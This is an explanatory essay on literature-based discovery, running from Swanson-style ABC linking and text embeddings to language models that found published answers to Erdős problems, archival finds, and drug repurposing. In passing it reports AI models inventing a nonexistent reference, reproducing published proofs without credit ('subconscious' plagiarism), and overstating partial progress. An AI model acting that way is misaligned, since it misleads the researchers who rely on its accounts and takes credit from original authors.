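Later programs replaced words with concepts. Marc Weeber and colleagues, for instance, matched the text of titles and abstracts to a medical vocabulary of more than a million concepts, each assigned to at least one of 135 types. A phrase such as "blood pressure" then counted as one item, as did a set of synonyms, and users could limit the search to links that passed through certain types of concept, such as genes or cell functions. The program no longer needed a stoplist, but it could connect only concepts that were already in the vocabulary.

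### Too many connections

Almost everything in medicine connects to almost everything else in two steps. Wren built a network of 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other terms from 12.9 million MEDLINE records, linking terms that appeared in the same record. The network had 10.9 million links, which directly connected only about one possible pair in 585. But some terms are extremely common ("blood" appeared in 17.5 per cent of the records), and a single link to one of these puts a rare term two steps from most of the network. Indirect connections are therefore easy to find but hard to choose between.

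The obvious way to rank candidates is to count how many Bs each shares with the starting term. When Wren did this, fish oil ranked 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium ranked 166th for migraine. A researcher checking ten candidates every working day would reach magnesium in the fourth week and fish oil after about five months, having worked through entries such as "blood", "females" and "males".

Wren tried to do better by measuring how informative each link was, with a version of the mutual information measure:

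score(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

P stands for the probability that a record mentions the term or terms. If A and B are unrelated and each appears in a tenth of all records, they will appear together in about a hundredth, which gives a score of 1. A score above 1 means that they appear together more often than chance would predict. Very common terms such as "blood" tend to score low. For a chain from A through B to C, Wren used the lower of the two scores, reasoning that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, and then combined the results for all the Bs.

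For 50 randomly chosen terms, Wren measured how quickly each ranking turned up well-established relationships. The new method scored 43 per cent and simple counting 9 per cent. Yet the new method ranked both of Swanson's discoveries lower than simple counting did, with fish oil at 1,512th and magnesium at 458th. A ranking can evidently be good at recovering well-known relationships but poor at finding overlooked ones.

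These figures give a fair idea of what someone who knows only the disease would face. They do not show where fish oil would have stood in 1986, because the records ran to 2003. They also come from open discovery, which Wren points out Swanson did not use in either case.

### Testing the programs

A program that proposes new hypotheses is hard to evaluate because nobody yet knows which of them are true. The most common test is whether it can repeat one of Swanson's discoveries using only papers published before he made it. Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay carried out the first independent replication in 1996, confirming Swanson's 1986 link between fish oil and Raynaud's. They used abstracts and chose terms with statistical measures. Bekhuis wrote in 2006 that almost everyone in the field was still evaluating programs on Swanson's earliest findings.

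Developers who replicate a known discovery already know the answer, so they can adjust the filters until fish oil appears near the top. The same settings may fail on the next disease. Thilakaratne and colleagues give the example of Arrowsmith, which reproduced other discoveries but failed to recover the links between arginine and somatomedin C. One group ran its program on only the 65 articles that Swanson had cited in his fish-oil paper, so most of the work of finding relevant articles was already done. Replication also doesn't measure the quality of a program's other output, and two programs that both find fish oil may differ greatly in how much rubbish they produce alongside it.

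Time-slicing avoids some of this. Researchers choose a cut-off date, give the program only the earlier literature, and check its predictions against pairs of terms that first appear together after that date. They can repeat the test for many starting terms (one study used 100) and compare programs by the share of their top-ranked predictions that are correct. Thilakaratne and colleagues consider time-slicing the most objective method available.

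Time-slicing has a serious flaw for anyone interested in neglect, because a prediction counts as correct only if scientists later took up the connection. Suppose a program had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's in 1980. If its developers had checked the literature up to 1985, they would have marked the prediction wrong, because nobody had yet made the connection in print. If they had checked up to 1995, they would have marked it right, and the study of mixed cryoglobulinaemia would have been enough to do so even though it found no significant effect. Time-slicing measures how well a program anticipates what scientists will write about, so proposing a connection that they overlook for another thirty years lowers the program's score.

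### Predicting thermoelectric materials

The best-known use of time-slicing comes from materials science. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) tried to use text alone to predict better thermoelectric materials, which convert a difference in temperature into electricity.

They used Word2vec, a method that trains a small neural network to predict which words occur near a given word. The team trained it on about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. In the process each of some 500,000 words acquired an embedding of 200 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts ended up with similar embeddings. Nobody gave the network any chemistry, but it picked some up. NiFe is a ferromagnetic alloy and IrMn an antiferromagnetic one, and their embeddings reflect this:

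ferromagnetic − NiFe + IrMn ≈ antiferromagnetic

The network got about half of such analogies right.

Word2vec treats chemical formulas as words, so Tshitoyan and colleagues could measure how close each one was to the word "thermoelectric". Some were close even though no abstract had mentioned them together with that word or a related one, and the team treated these materials as predicted thermoelectrics. The reasoning resembles Swanson's, but with many linking terms, or Bs, at once. One compound of caesium, silver, gallium and selenium was linked to "thermoelectric" through terms such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which often occur near the names of known thermoelectrics.

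They first compared the predictions with a database of physical calculations of the power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance. The ten highest-ranked candidates in the database had an average calculated power factor 3.6 times the average for candidates overall and 2.4 times the average for known thermoelectric materials. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the ranking from text also matched the measured power factors better than the physical calculations did (a rank correlation of 59 per cent, against 31).

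To test the network against history, the team trained it from scratch on 18 sets of abstracts, with cut-off years from 2001 to 2018, and took the top 50 predictions each time. On average, these materials were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to appear in the literature as thermoelectrics within five years. But many of the unstudied materials were never plausible thermoelectrics. When the random choice came only from materials with a nonzero calculated band gap, which most thermoelectrics need, the predicted materials were three times as likely to appear. This comparison is more useful because any materials scientist would apply such a filter first. The study did not compare the network with an expert's own list.

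Researchers reported CuGaTe₂, one of the top five predictions from the 2009 test, as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it is now among the best. They suggested two more of the five about eight or nine years after the prediction. Nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019, and both contain toxic or expensive elements. In the tally for the top 50, a prediction counted as correct once an abstract mentioned the material alongside a thermoelectric term, whether or not the material performed well. The result therefore shows that the literature contained early signs of where the field was heading, but it does not measure what share of predictions led to a good material.

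The method resembles its predecessors more than it might seem to. The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that Word2vec approximates a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict. The entries are logarithms of the same kind of ratio Wren used, although Word2vec counts words within a few places of each other rather than anywhere in an abstract. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) still calls the 2019 study the defining demonstration of what embeddings can reveal, but says their main limitation is that each word has a single embedding whatever its context. For example, "lead" has the same embedding whether it means the metal in a battery or the verb in "lead to".

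### Why few scientists used these tools

By late 2021 there were 1,928 publications on literature-based discovery. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues estimated that the main research groups had produced roughly 25 specific medical hypotheses. Specialists in the method had carried out most of the published analyses, although a few independent laboratories had used Arrowsmith. The field was mainly producing methods, and most of the people who could have tested its hypotheses worked outside it.

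*EpiphaNet* (2010), which describes a discovery tool, noted that librarians and information scientists had received Swanson's ideas well but that the ideas had made little headway in biomedical research. In *Rediscovering Don Swanson* (2017), Smalheiser wrote that scientists in general still did not know such tools existed.

Smalheiser and colleagues give several reasons why no tool became part of a scientist's daily routine in the way that Google Scholar did. The developers published in journals and spoke at conferences that laboratory scientists do not follow. Biology students learn to search for papers but not for hypotheses. The programs were slow, took some training to use, and often did not show why a suggestion was attractive.

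Developers also rarely found out what users needed. Thilakaratne and colleagues found few studies in which anyone outside the development team tried the program. In one exception, one expert and one advanced undergraduate used EpiphaNet for a combined six and a half hours or so.

Better design would probably have helped, but it is unlikely to have been enough. Most scientists already have more ideas than they can test. A list of a thousand candidates gives them even more, and someone still has to read papers from an unfamiliar field to see which ones make sense. Swanson was willing to do that for diseases he had himself. The approach caught on most in drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, where the number of candidates is limited and doctors already know a good deal about their safety.

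### What language models add

*Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) identifies three limits of the older systems. These systems could not handle the volume of new publications, depended on structured vocabularies, and needed experts at nearly every stage. Language models ease all three limits to some extent.

Language models offer the most immediate gain in extracting facts. Many graph-based systems rely on SemRep, a program that turns sentences into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "fish oil – treats – Raynaud's disease". SemRep looks up each term in a medical vocabulary, and in some evaluations up to 27 per cent of its errors came from failing to identify or match terms. A language model can use the surrounding sentence to work out what a term means. It can also distinguish "raises" from "lowers",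 which is impossible using only a list of shared words. Because it does not need a specialist vocabulary for every field, it could extend the method beyond medicine. Kastrin and colleagues blame the lack of such vocabularies for the slow progress of literature-based discovery in the humanities and social sciences.

Language models can also filter candidate pairs. Preiss (2025), in *A hybrid approach to literature-based discovery*, kept the ABC structure but used a language model, prompted with a few examples, to extract relations from abstracts, and later used the model to remove unpromising pairs. In some runs, this filtering step also drew on retrieved background documents. Compared with a system based on SemRep, the approach captured more relations and left fewer candidates to check.

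A shorter list is an improvement only if the good hypotheses are still on it. A language model learns what is probable from existing text, which by definition lacks connections that nobody has made. A model used to judge hypotheses might therefore reject the most original ones along with the absurd ones. It might equally identify a plausible mechanism that a word count would miss. Developers would have to measure which happens more often, because a drop in the number of candidates does not show whether the good ones were kept.

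Other systems drop the ABC structure. SciMON, for example, writes hypotheses as full sentences, which can include conditions and context that a bare link between A and C leaves out. It compares each draft with published work and revises it until it is sufficiently different. According to Kastrin and colleagues, SciMON's developers found its ideas more original and deeper than those of GPT-4, though GPT-4 is now several generations old. Readers have more to check, however, because any sentence in a fluent paragraph can contain a subtle mistake, whereas a link between two terms is either in the literature or not.

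Kastrin and colleagues also regard explaining predictions as an essential and still unsolved problem. Arrowsmith's suggestions were crude, but users could see the titles behind each one, whereas a neural network may give a candidate a high score without showing the evidence for it. One remedy is to combine the two approaches. In work on drugs for COVID-19, researchers used a language model to help select reliable statements for a graph, and other algorithms then predicted the missing links. Smalheiser and colleagues suggest that a closed search with a tool like Arrowsmith can then show a doctor the chain of findings between a proposed drug and the disease.

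Language models also make both usual tests harder to trust. The training data of a recent model very probably includes many accounts of the fish-oil discovery, so repeating it doesn't show that the model can find new links. Time-slicing has the same problem unless the model's training text stops at the cut-off date. Tshitoyan and colleagues could train 18 small networks to meet that condition, but training even one large language model from scratch costs far more. A cleaner alternative is to record a model's hypotheses now and wait for somebody to test them.

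## What have language models found in mathematics and historical records?

Language models have found dozens of published answers to mathematical questions that specialists thought were open. In historical archives, they have found a few eyewitness accounts that nobody seems to have noticed. They have also presented old results as new, and their users have often believed them. Most of the evidence comes from Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems, which lists the status of more than a thousand questions. Mathematicians can usually check quickly whether an answer is correct, but finding out whether it is new can take much longer.

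### The October 2025 announcement

Bloom started his list in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems other mathematicians had solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). At the end of October 2025, the list contained 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open".

One evening that month Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and noticed problem 339, which looked too easy to be unsolved. He told Scientific American, in *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, that he used to search Google in such cases until he found a reference. This time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him one immediately. He contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had gone on leave to work for OpenAI, and together they ran GPT-5 on every problem marked open and found published solutions to ten.

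The first public post about problem 339 was accurate. As quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, it put "solved" in inverted commas and explained that the model had found that someone solved the problem 20 years earlier. Sellke then posted about ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, later wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, which changed a claim about how a database listed the problems into a claim that nobody had solved them.

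Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports his explanation that GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and that "open" on his site means only that he is not aware of a solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. Bloom added that the model's ability to search the literature was impressive without the exaggeration.

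In November, Sawhney and Sellke published a fuller account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection Weil co-authored. Their account lists the ten solutions, partial results on ten other problems rather than eleven, and a corrected misprint in the statement of one more.

### Why ordinary searches had missed the answers

Erdős scattered his problems over more than 1,500 papers, and the solutions are just as scattered. Bloom's numbering does not help in searching older work, since no paper from before 2024 mentions "problem 339". A paper's title may not identify the problem either. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He eventually found that "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved it in 1976.

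Problem 339 concerns a set of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of at most *r* of its members. It asks whether the sums of exactly *r* different members must make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed it in a 100-page paper that contains many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. Spending ten minutes on each citing paper would take about three working weeks. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on its first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page.

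Problem 515 is about an integral, so there was no obvious phrase to search for. The 1984 paper that answers it is about a wider class of functions, called subharmonic, and the integral does not appear there in Erdős's form. The logarithm of the size of Erdős's function is subharmonic, so the paper's general theorem applies, provided its definition of "subharmonic" allows the value minus infinity, which the logarithm takes wherever the function is zero. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages that show it does. Later it found a 256-page survey in which the connection appears on page 27.

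For Problem 750, GPT-5 had to make a deduction as well as find a paper. Part of the question is whether a certain kind of infinite network can exist in which any *m* points include nearly *m*/2 with no links among them. The paper that GPT-5 found proves a different result, about a network in which any *m* points include at least (1 − ε)*m*, for a small fixed ε, that split into two sides with links only between the sides. The larger side therefore has at least (1 − ε)*m*/2 points and no links within it, as the problem requires. GPT-5 made this deduction without being asked, which a keyword search could not have done.

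Problem 1043, which Christian Pommerenke answered in passing, is about the region of the plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. Erdős and two colleagues asked in 1958 whether such a region always casts a shadow of length 2 or less on some line. Pommerenke's remark, which relies on his earlier paper in German, gives an example where every shadow is longer than 2.386. The 1958 paper posed 15 other problems, and Pommerenke's article presented solutions to several of them more prominently, so readers had little reason to look there for an answer to this one.

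Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references in this exercise, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. In the same collection, Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge, describes a more mixed experience. GPT-5 gave him a nonexistent paper, attributed to someone who had written on closely related topics. When he complained, it named a real and highly relevant paper but got the authors wrong. An expert can recover from errors like these in minutes by checking whether the right paper contains the theorem.

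Searching by meaning can also help researchers who already have a result find related work in other fields. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, and his colleagues had proved a theorem about covering a convex region with a small number of points, so that every point in the region is within a constant factor of one of them in each coordinate. He gave GPT-5 the unpublished statement and asked what it resembled. GPT-5 first named a paper from 2000 on choosing between options that score differently on several criteria. The link looked invented at first, but when he worked through the proof, he found that the two fields were using nearly the same concept under different names. The team then extended their theorem to improve on the older result for convex problems.

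### Counting the old answers

Google DeepMind later made a larger attempt, described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), running a system called Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom had marked open. AI checks in ordinary language narrowed down the candidate answers, and human experts then judged whether the remaining answers were correct and new. This left 13 problems. In the abstract, Feng and colleagues count eight with solutions already in print and five with solutions that seemed new.

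That split keeps shifting towards old results. A week after posting the paper, the team moved problem 935 out of the "new" group because a reader recognised the argument. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine was reporting nine old results and four new ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. This is convincing for the 13, but many of the other 687 may be very hard.

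A public wiki that Terence Tao started keeps wider records of AI work on the Erdős problems. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Tao among its authors, counted its entries up to 30 June 2026. Four of its categories concern earlier literature or the lack of it:

| Category | Problems | Entries | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 77 | 84 | Someone used AI to look for earlier or related work |
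| AI standalone | 57 | 61 | Little human involvement; nobody has identified comparable earlier work |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 | Little human involvement; someone identified comparable work afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 | Little human involvement; people knew of comparable work beforehand |

Jiang and colleagues warn that the wiki's categories overlap and that it mixes full, partial, incorrect and unverified results, so the 77 problems in the first row are not 77 recovered solutions. They also warn that nobody recorded how many problems people tried without success.

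The second and third rows give a rough idea of how common rediscovery is. Together they contain 86 entries in which an AI system produced an answer and nobody knew of comparable work at the time. Somebody later found such work for 25 of them, or 29 per cent. The true share could well be higher, because an entry moves from the second row to the third whenever someone finds an old paper. Contributors chose what to record, so the figure may not hold for AI mathematics outside the wiki.

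Literature searches have still changed the database quickly. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems moved from open to solved, or between five and six a month. Between October 2025 and February 2026, AI tools helped move about 100 more, mostly by finding old papers, according to Scientific American. That is about 25 a month. AI does not account for all of the increase, because Bloom added a comments section in August 2025 that attracted many new volunteers.

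### What a failed search is worth

The "soft certificates" on Bloom's site, reports of AI searches that found no answer, are only weak evidence that a problem is open. How much one is worth depends on how often the search would succeed if there were something to find. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that an answer is in print, and *s* the chance that the search would find an answer that exists. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is in print after a failed search is

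*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the chance *p* that an answer already exists is 10 per cent. A failed search lowers that chance to about 3 per cent if the search finds seven in ten existing answers, but only to about 7 per cent if it finds three in ten. A second search with the same model is likely to miss the same papers, including any that the model cannot open, so it lowers the chance by less than an independent search would.

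On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for Erdős problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had produced using GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. It was the second time this had happened to Barreto, who asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

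Mathematicians can forget even their own results. First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians set problems they have solved but not published. Before the first round, in February 2026, the organisers tried the questions on language models to check that the answers were not in the training data. A partial proof for one problem, set by the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, soon turned up in an archived copy of his own website, where he had overlooked it.

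A failed search is more informative if *s* has been measured. In *I Pointed AI at 400 Years of Historical Archives* (2026), software engineer Jesse Waites says he would not trust a search that found nothing until the same search had found items he already knew were there. His test items included the volcanic eruptions of Laki in 1783 and Tambora in 1815. Mathematicians could do the same by hiding the known references for some solved problems and checking how many a model recovers. This would probably overestimate the model's ability to find overlooked answers, since known answers tend to be easier to find.

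### A dodo, a meteorite and a Maya site

Another of Waites's test items concerned the dodo. On 1 October 2026 the historian Benjamin Breen described using Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to search the records of the Dutch East India Company, which traded across Asia from 1602 until the end of the eighteenth century. A project called GLOBALISE has turned millions of the company's handwritten pages into searchable text. In a ship's journal from 1615, Breen found a new eyewitness record of the now-extinct bird, which says that sailors on Mauritius "caught many tortoises, dodos". Although a ship's journal is not a published result in the usual sense, researchers can overlook an online transcription in much the same way.

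Waites tried to extend the method to other questions. The collection has 4.35 million pages, which he reckoned would take one person about 70 years to read. Word searches work poorly on it because the software that reads the handwriting makes mistakes and the clerks spelled "rhinoceros" in about fifteen ways. He therefore worked in stages:

1. A home computer converted 5.7 million passages into embeddings overnight, so that he could search by meaning.
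2. A small, cheap model screened the results by answering narrow questions, such as whether a passage described a real animal. Screening 59,000 mentions of elephants cost about three dollars.
3. A larger model translated the few dozen passages that remained and extracted dates and places.
4. An AI agent compared each transcription with a scan of the original page.
5. Waites looked for each find in the catalogues that specialists use.

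The finds include accounts of three rhinoceroses, some volcanic eruptions and a meteorite. The meteorite appears in a letter that a newspaper in Java reprinted in December 1812. The letter's author, an officer camped in western India, described a stone of at least four pounds that had fallen near a village that August. Anyone can read the page and confirm that it mentions the stone, but it is harder to be sure that the report is new, because a catalogue search that finds nothing may have missed an earlier record.

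A month later, a similar check missed a published finding. Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, announced in November 2026 that his agents had discovered an unreported Maya site in Mexico. They had analysed data from NASA lidar, which uses laser pulses from the air to map the ground beneath a forest. The project took less than 72 hours, including an official reply from the Mexican government. As Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site*, the archaeologist Sarah Parcak then pointed out that Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had already published the site. Miotti conceded that his agents had gone through the literature and missed it.

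The site was missing from the Mexican government's database, so the official check did not catch the mistake either. Estrada-Belli's team had published their work in a 2025 paper that estimated the ancient Maya population from lidar data covering 95,000 square kilometres. A reader looking for one site might overlook a paper about the population of a whole civilisation, as readers of Pommerenke overlooked his remark. The specialists recognised the site at once, and asking one of them before the announcement would have taken little effort.

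### Rediscovery or copying?

When a model produces an answer that is already in print, it may have worked the answer out independently or reproduced it from its training data. The result looks the same either way, but only working it out independently would be evidence that the model can solve problems. Reproducing it also deprives the original author of credit.

Feng and colleagues classed four of their cases as independent rediscoveries, and the evidence for independence varies a good deal between them. Problem 397 is about central binomial coefficients. The *m*th of these, written C(*m*) here, is the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*. Erdős and Graham asked whether only finitely many products of these numbers are equal to each other. Aletheia found a recipe that gives infinitely many equal pairs, the first of which is

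C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49)

This is easy to check, since C(3) is 20, C(4) is 70, C(2) is 6, C(6) is 924, and C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records that the problem turned out to be essentially the same as a question in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A commenter on a forum for such questions had thought it "too easy". The team searched the log of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that Aletheia had not taken the solution directly from an earlier source, but acknowledged that the log could not show what the model had absorbed in training.

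They could also rule that out for problem 935. Aletheia's construction matched one that Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, had posted under another problem on 20 November 2025. The model's training data ended before that date, and the log showed no visit to the page. Aletheia must therefore have reached the construction without copying van Doorn's comment, although the ingredients are standard and the argument is about as hard as a graduate-level exercise.

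Problem 1089 points the other way. It asks how many points in a space of many dimensions are enough to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Two mathematicians had answered it in a remark in 1981, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia never opened their paper, but its log repeatedly mentions the sequel, whose bibliographic details are very similar. Feng and colleagues call this a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism. (Scientific American credits Gemini with finding the 1981 remark, but according to Feng and colleagues the human experts found it.)

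A proof that differs from the published one is a good sign that a model did not simply recall it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on optimisation and asked it to improve the main theorem, which held for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the function bends. A second version of the paper had already raised the limit to 1.75/*L*. GPT-5 Pro reached 1.5/*L* without searching the web, and its proof was quite different from the one in the second version. If the model had merely recalled the second version, it should have given 1.75/*L*.

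In the error-correcting codes case, GPT-5 gave Guruswami and Gopalan Noga Alon's proof without naming its source. Their first sessions asked the model to solve the problem. The later query that led to Alon's paper began by asking whether the model knew anything about the question, but it also went to a stronger model, so it is unclear which change made the difference. Anyone who gets a new proof from a model can still take a few minutes to ask about the literature in a fresh session.

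Failing to credit Alon is unfair, and it also harms readers, who lose the surrounding theorems and any later corrections. They may then cite the newer paper instead, which can leave the original even more neglected.

### When the proof is new

It is no longer reasonable to assume that a language model's solution to an open problem is either wrong or already in print. In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, about when certain products of factorials divide one another, and nobody could find an earlier solution. In May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. The same month, a DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open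 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. In September OpenAI released a proposed solution, with a computer-checked proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Jiang and colleagues report that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, called the problem "apparently" settled but said it would not hurry its evaluation.

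Readers can now mistake an old result for a discovery, or dismiss a discovery as something the model must have read. Checking a formal proof by computer does not help with either mistake. It can confirm that each step follows but, as Jiang and colleagues point out, it cannot show whether anyone has proved the theorem before.

Results can also be partly new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a proof whose strategy resembles one that Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used on similar questions. Pomerance's theorem dealt with a gap of fixed size, while the new proof lets the gap grow with the logarithm of the numbers involved. After seeing an early draft, Pomerance extended his own method to reach similar results. The solution was new but within fairly easy reach of a neglected method, as a good literature search would have shown readers.

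Disputes over credit have grown along with the results. Tangermann reports that mathematicians have accused OpenAI of relying on plagiarism in some of its recent proofs. Those complaints concern people who were actively working on the same problems rather than neglected findings, but they raise the same question of where a model's ideas came from, which outsiders cannot answer without access to the logs and the training data.

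Some tests have begun to score attribution separately. In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, thirty experts marked five AI systems' work on ten problems for correctness, exposition and attribution. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed nine of the ten for correctness but earned full marks for exposition on only four, so correctness is a poor guide to the other qualities. The problems' authors had kept their solutions private, so a system could not copy a whole published answer, but it could still use someone's lemma or method without acknowledgement. A separate attribution score gives developers a reason to prevent that.

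Such problems test discovery only while their answers are unpublished. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, warns that once someone resolves a conjecture, later models may learn the proof in training and reproduce it. *OpenFrontiers* therefore moves solved problems out of its open collection. In 2026 it moved four, including the question of whether ζ(5) is irrational, to a separate set for testing rediscovery.

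## What has literature mining delivered in medicine?

Literature mining, which uses software to extract and connect findings from large numbers of papers, has contributed to at least one treatment that saves lives. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, a search of published research identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment, and it reduces deaths among people in hospital with the disease. Other results are less certain. A man close to death from Castleman disease recovered on a drug that a program had ranked first, but he is only one patient. Folinic acid seemed to be a neglected treatment for autism, but a journal later retracted one of the largest trials of it.

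Most of this work is drug repurposing. Doctors can prescribe approved drugs "off-label", for conditions not on the label, so an idea from an old paper can reach a patient within days, even if it is wrong.

### Scoring every drug against every disease

Every Cure, an American non-profit, tries to do this for the whole of medicine. Its co-founder David Fajgenbaum, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has Castleman disease himself. He nearly died five times before he studied his own blood and began taking sirolimus, a drug for kidney-transplant patients. He has been in remission for more than 11 years.

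Every Cure counts about 4,000 approved drugs and 18,500 diseases, which makes 74 million pairs. Its system works roughly like this:

1. Software extracts facts from papers and databases and merges them into one large graph, called a knowledge graph.
2. A program gives each drug, gene or disease in the graph an embedding that reflects its connections.
3. Developers train a model on known treatments, and the model then scores every other pair of drug and disease.
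4. Doctors review promising pairs, and developers use their verdicts to improve the ranking.

The ABC model needs a chain that links a drug to a disease, whereas a trained model can combine many weak connections because it learns which connections successful treatments usually have. But it probably favours treatments similar to those doctors already use. A comparable system, TxGNN, ranked nearly 8,000 drugs for more than 17,000 diseases, and Bio-IT World's *AI Points to Drug Repurposing Opportunities for Diseases Without Cures* (2024) reports that many of TxGNN's top-ranked drugs matched existing off-label prescribing. These matches are some evidence that the rankings are accurate, but patients gain little when the system suggests drugs that doctors already prescribe.

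Every Cure now publishes its scores for all drug-disease pairs, but warns that they indicate biological plausibility, not repurposing potential. A drug can act on the right protein and still be too toxic, or worse than an existing treatment.

People assess very few of the drug-disease pairs that the software scores. According to Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the team had assessed about 8,000 of the 75 million pairs. It gave 99 a medical review and 16 a deeper one, its scientific advisers endorsed 11, and nine became active programs. The team assesses more than 1,000 pairs a month. At that rate it would need about 6,000 years to assess them all, so in practice nobody will look at a pair that the software ranks low.

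Every Cure also takes ideas from doctors and patients, so its nine programs can't all be counted as AI discoveries. It can be hard to tell whether a person or the AI found a treatment. In one account, Every Cure credits its platform with identifying drugs for a dying patient with POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder. In what seems to be the same case in the annual report, Fajgenbaum suggested three drugs for multiple myeloma, a similar disease, after the patient's girlfriend contacted him. A specialist might well think of those drugs without the platform.

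One of the best finds came from ordinary reading. In 2016 Fajgenbaum's uncle Michael had angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, and doctors gave him three months to live. Fajgenbaum found a little-noticed 2013 paper that reported high levels of the protein PD-L1 in several angiosarcomas. Michael's tumour had high levels too, which suggested treating him with pembrolizumab, a drug already approved for other cancers. Nine years later he was free of cancer, and American treatment guidelines now recommend the drug for angiosarcoma.

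### One patient with Castleman disease

In idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, the immune system floods the body with inflammatory proteins, and several organs may fail at once. Between 25 and 35 per cent of patients die within five years. Siltuximab, the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for the disease, blocks a protein called interleukin-6 and works in 40 to 50 per cent of patients.

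*A translational approach to identifying and targeting TNF signaling* (Mumau, Irvine and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-year-old man for whom almost every treatment had failed. He had tried drugs that block interleukin-6, interleukin-1 and the enzyme BTK, as well as chemotherapy and a transplant of his own stem cells. Several of his organs were malfunctioning, and he was preparing for hospice care.

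The team used a graph with 3.7 million points and 18.3 million lines, drawn from 70 public sources. Apart from drugs that block interleukin-6, the model's first choice was adalimumab, which doctors prescribe for arthritis and Crohn's disease. Adalimumab blocks tumour necrosis factor (TNF), another inflammatory protein. These are some of the scores:

| Rank | Drug | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
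| 1 | Adalimumab | Blocks TNF | 0.8374 |
| 2 | Rituximab | Removes B cells | 0.8339 |
| 3 | Certolizumab pegol | Blocks TNF | 0.8261 |
| 63 | Ruxolitinib | Blocks the enzymes JAK1 and JAK2 | 0.7701 |
| 177 | Temsirolimus | Blocks mTOR | 0.7533 |
| 253 | Sarilumab | Blocks the interleukin-6 receptor | 0.7473 |

The list contains good ideas, but their order is less meaningful than it seems. The top two scores differ by only 0.0035, and rituximab was already the second most prescribed drug for the disease. Sarilumab ranked 253rd, although it acts on the same pathway as siltuximab, the approved treatment. Temsirolimus ranked 177th, although it has the same target as sirolimus, the drug that keeps Fajgenbaum alive. His team does not simply follow the ranking either. Penn Medicine's *AI tool helps find life-saving medicine for rare disease* (2025) reports that the team's next planned trial was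 of a drug that, like ruxolitinib, blocks JAK1 and JAK2.

Laboratory work gave the team a reason to try adalimumab that did not depend on the graph. *Identifying and Targeting TNF Signaling in Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease* (Mumau, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared blood from 26 patients who had the most severe form of the disease with blood from 15 healthy people. The patients had more TNF signalling. When the researchers stimulated one type of immune cell, 43 per cent of the patients' cells made TNF, against 17 per cent of the healthy people's. A very sick body might produce more TNF anyway, so this doesn't prove that TNF drives the disease.

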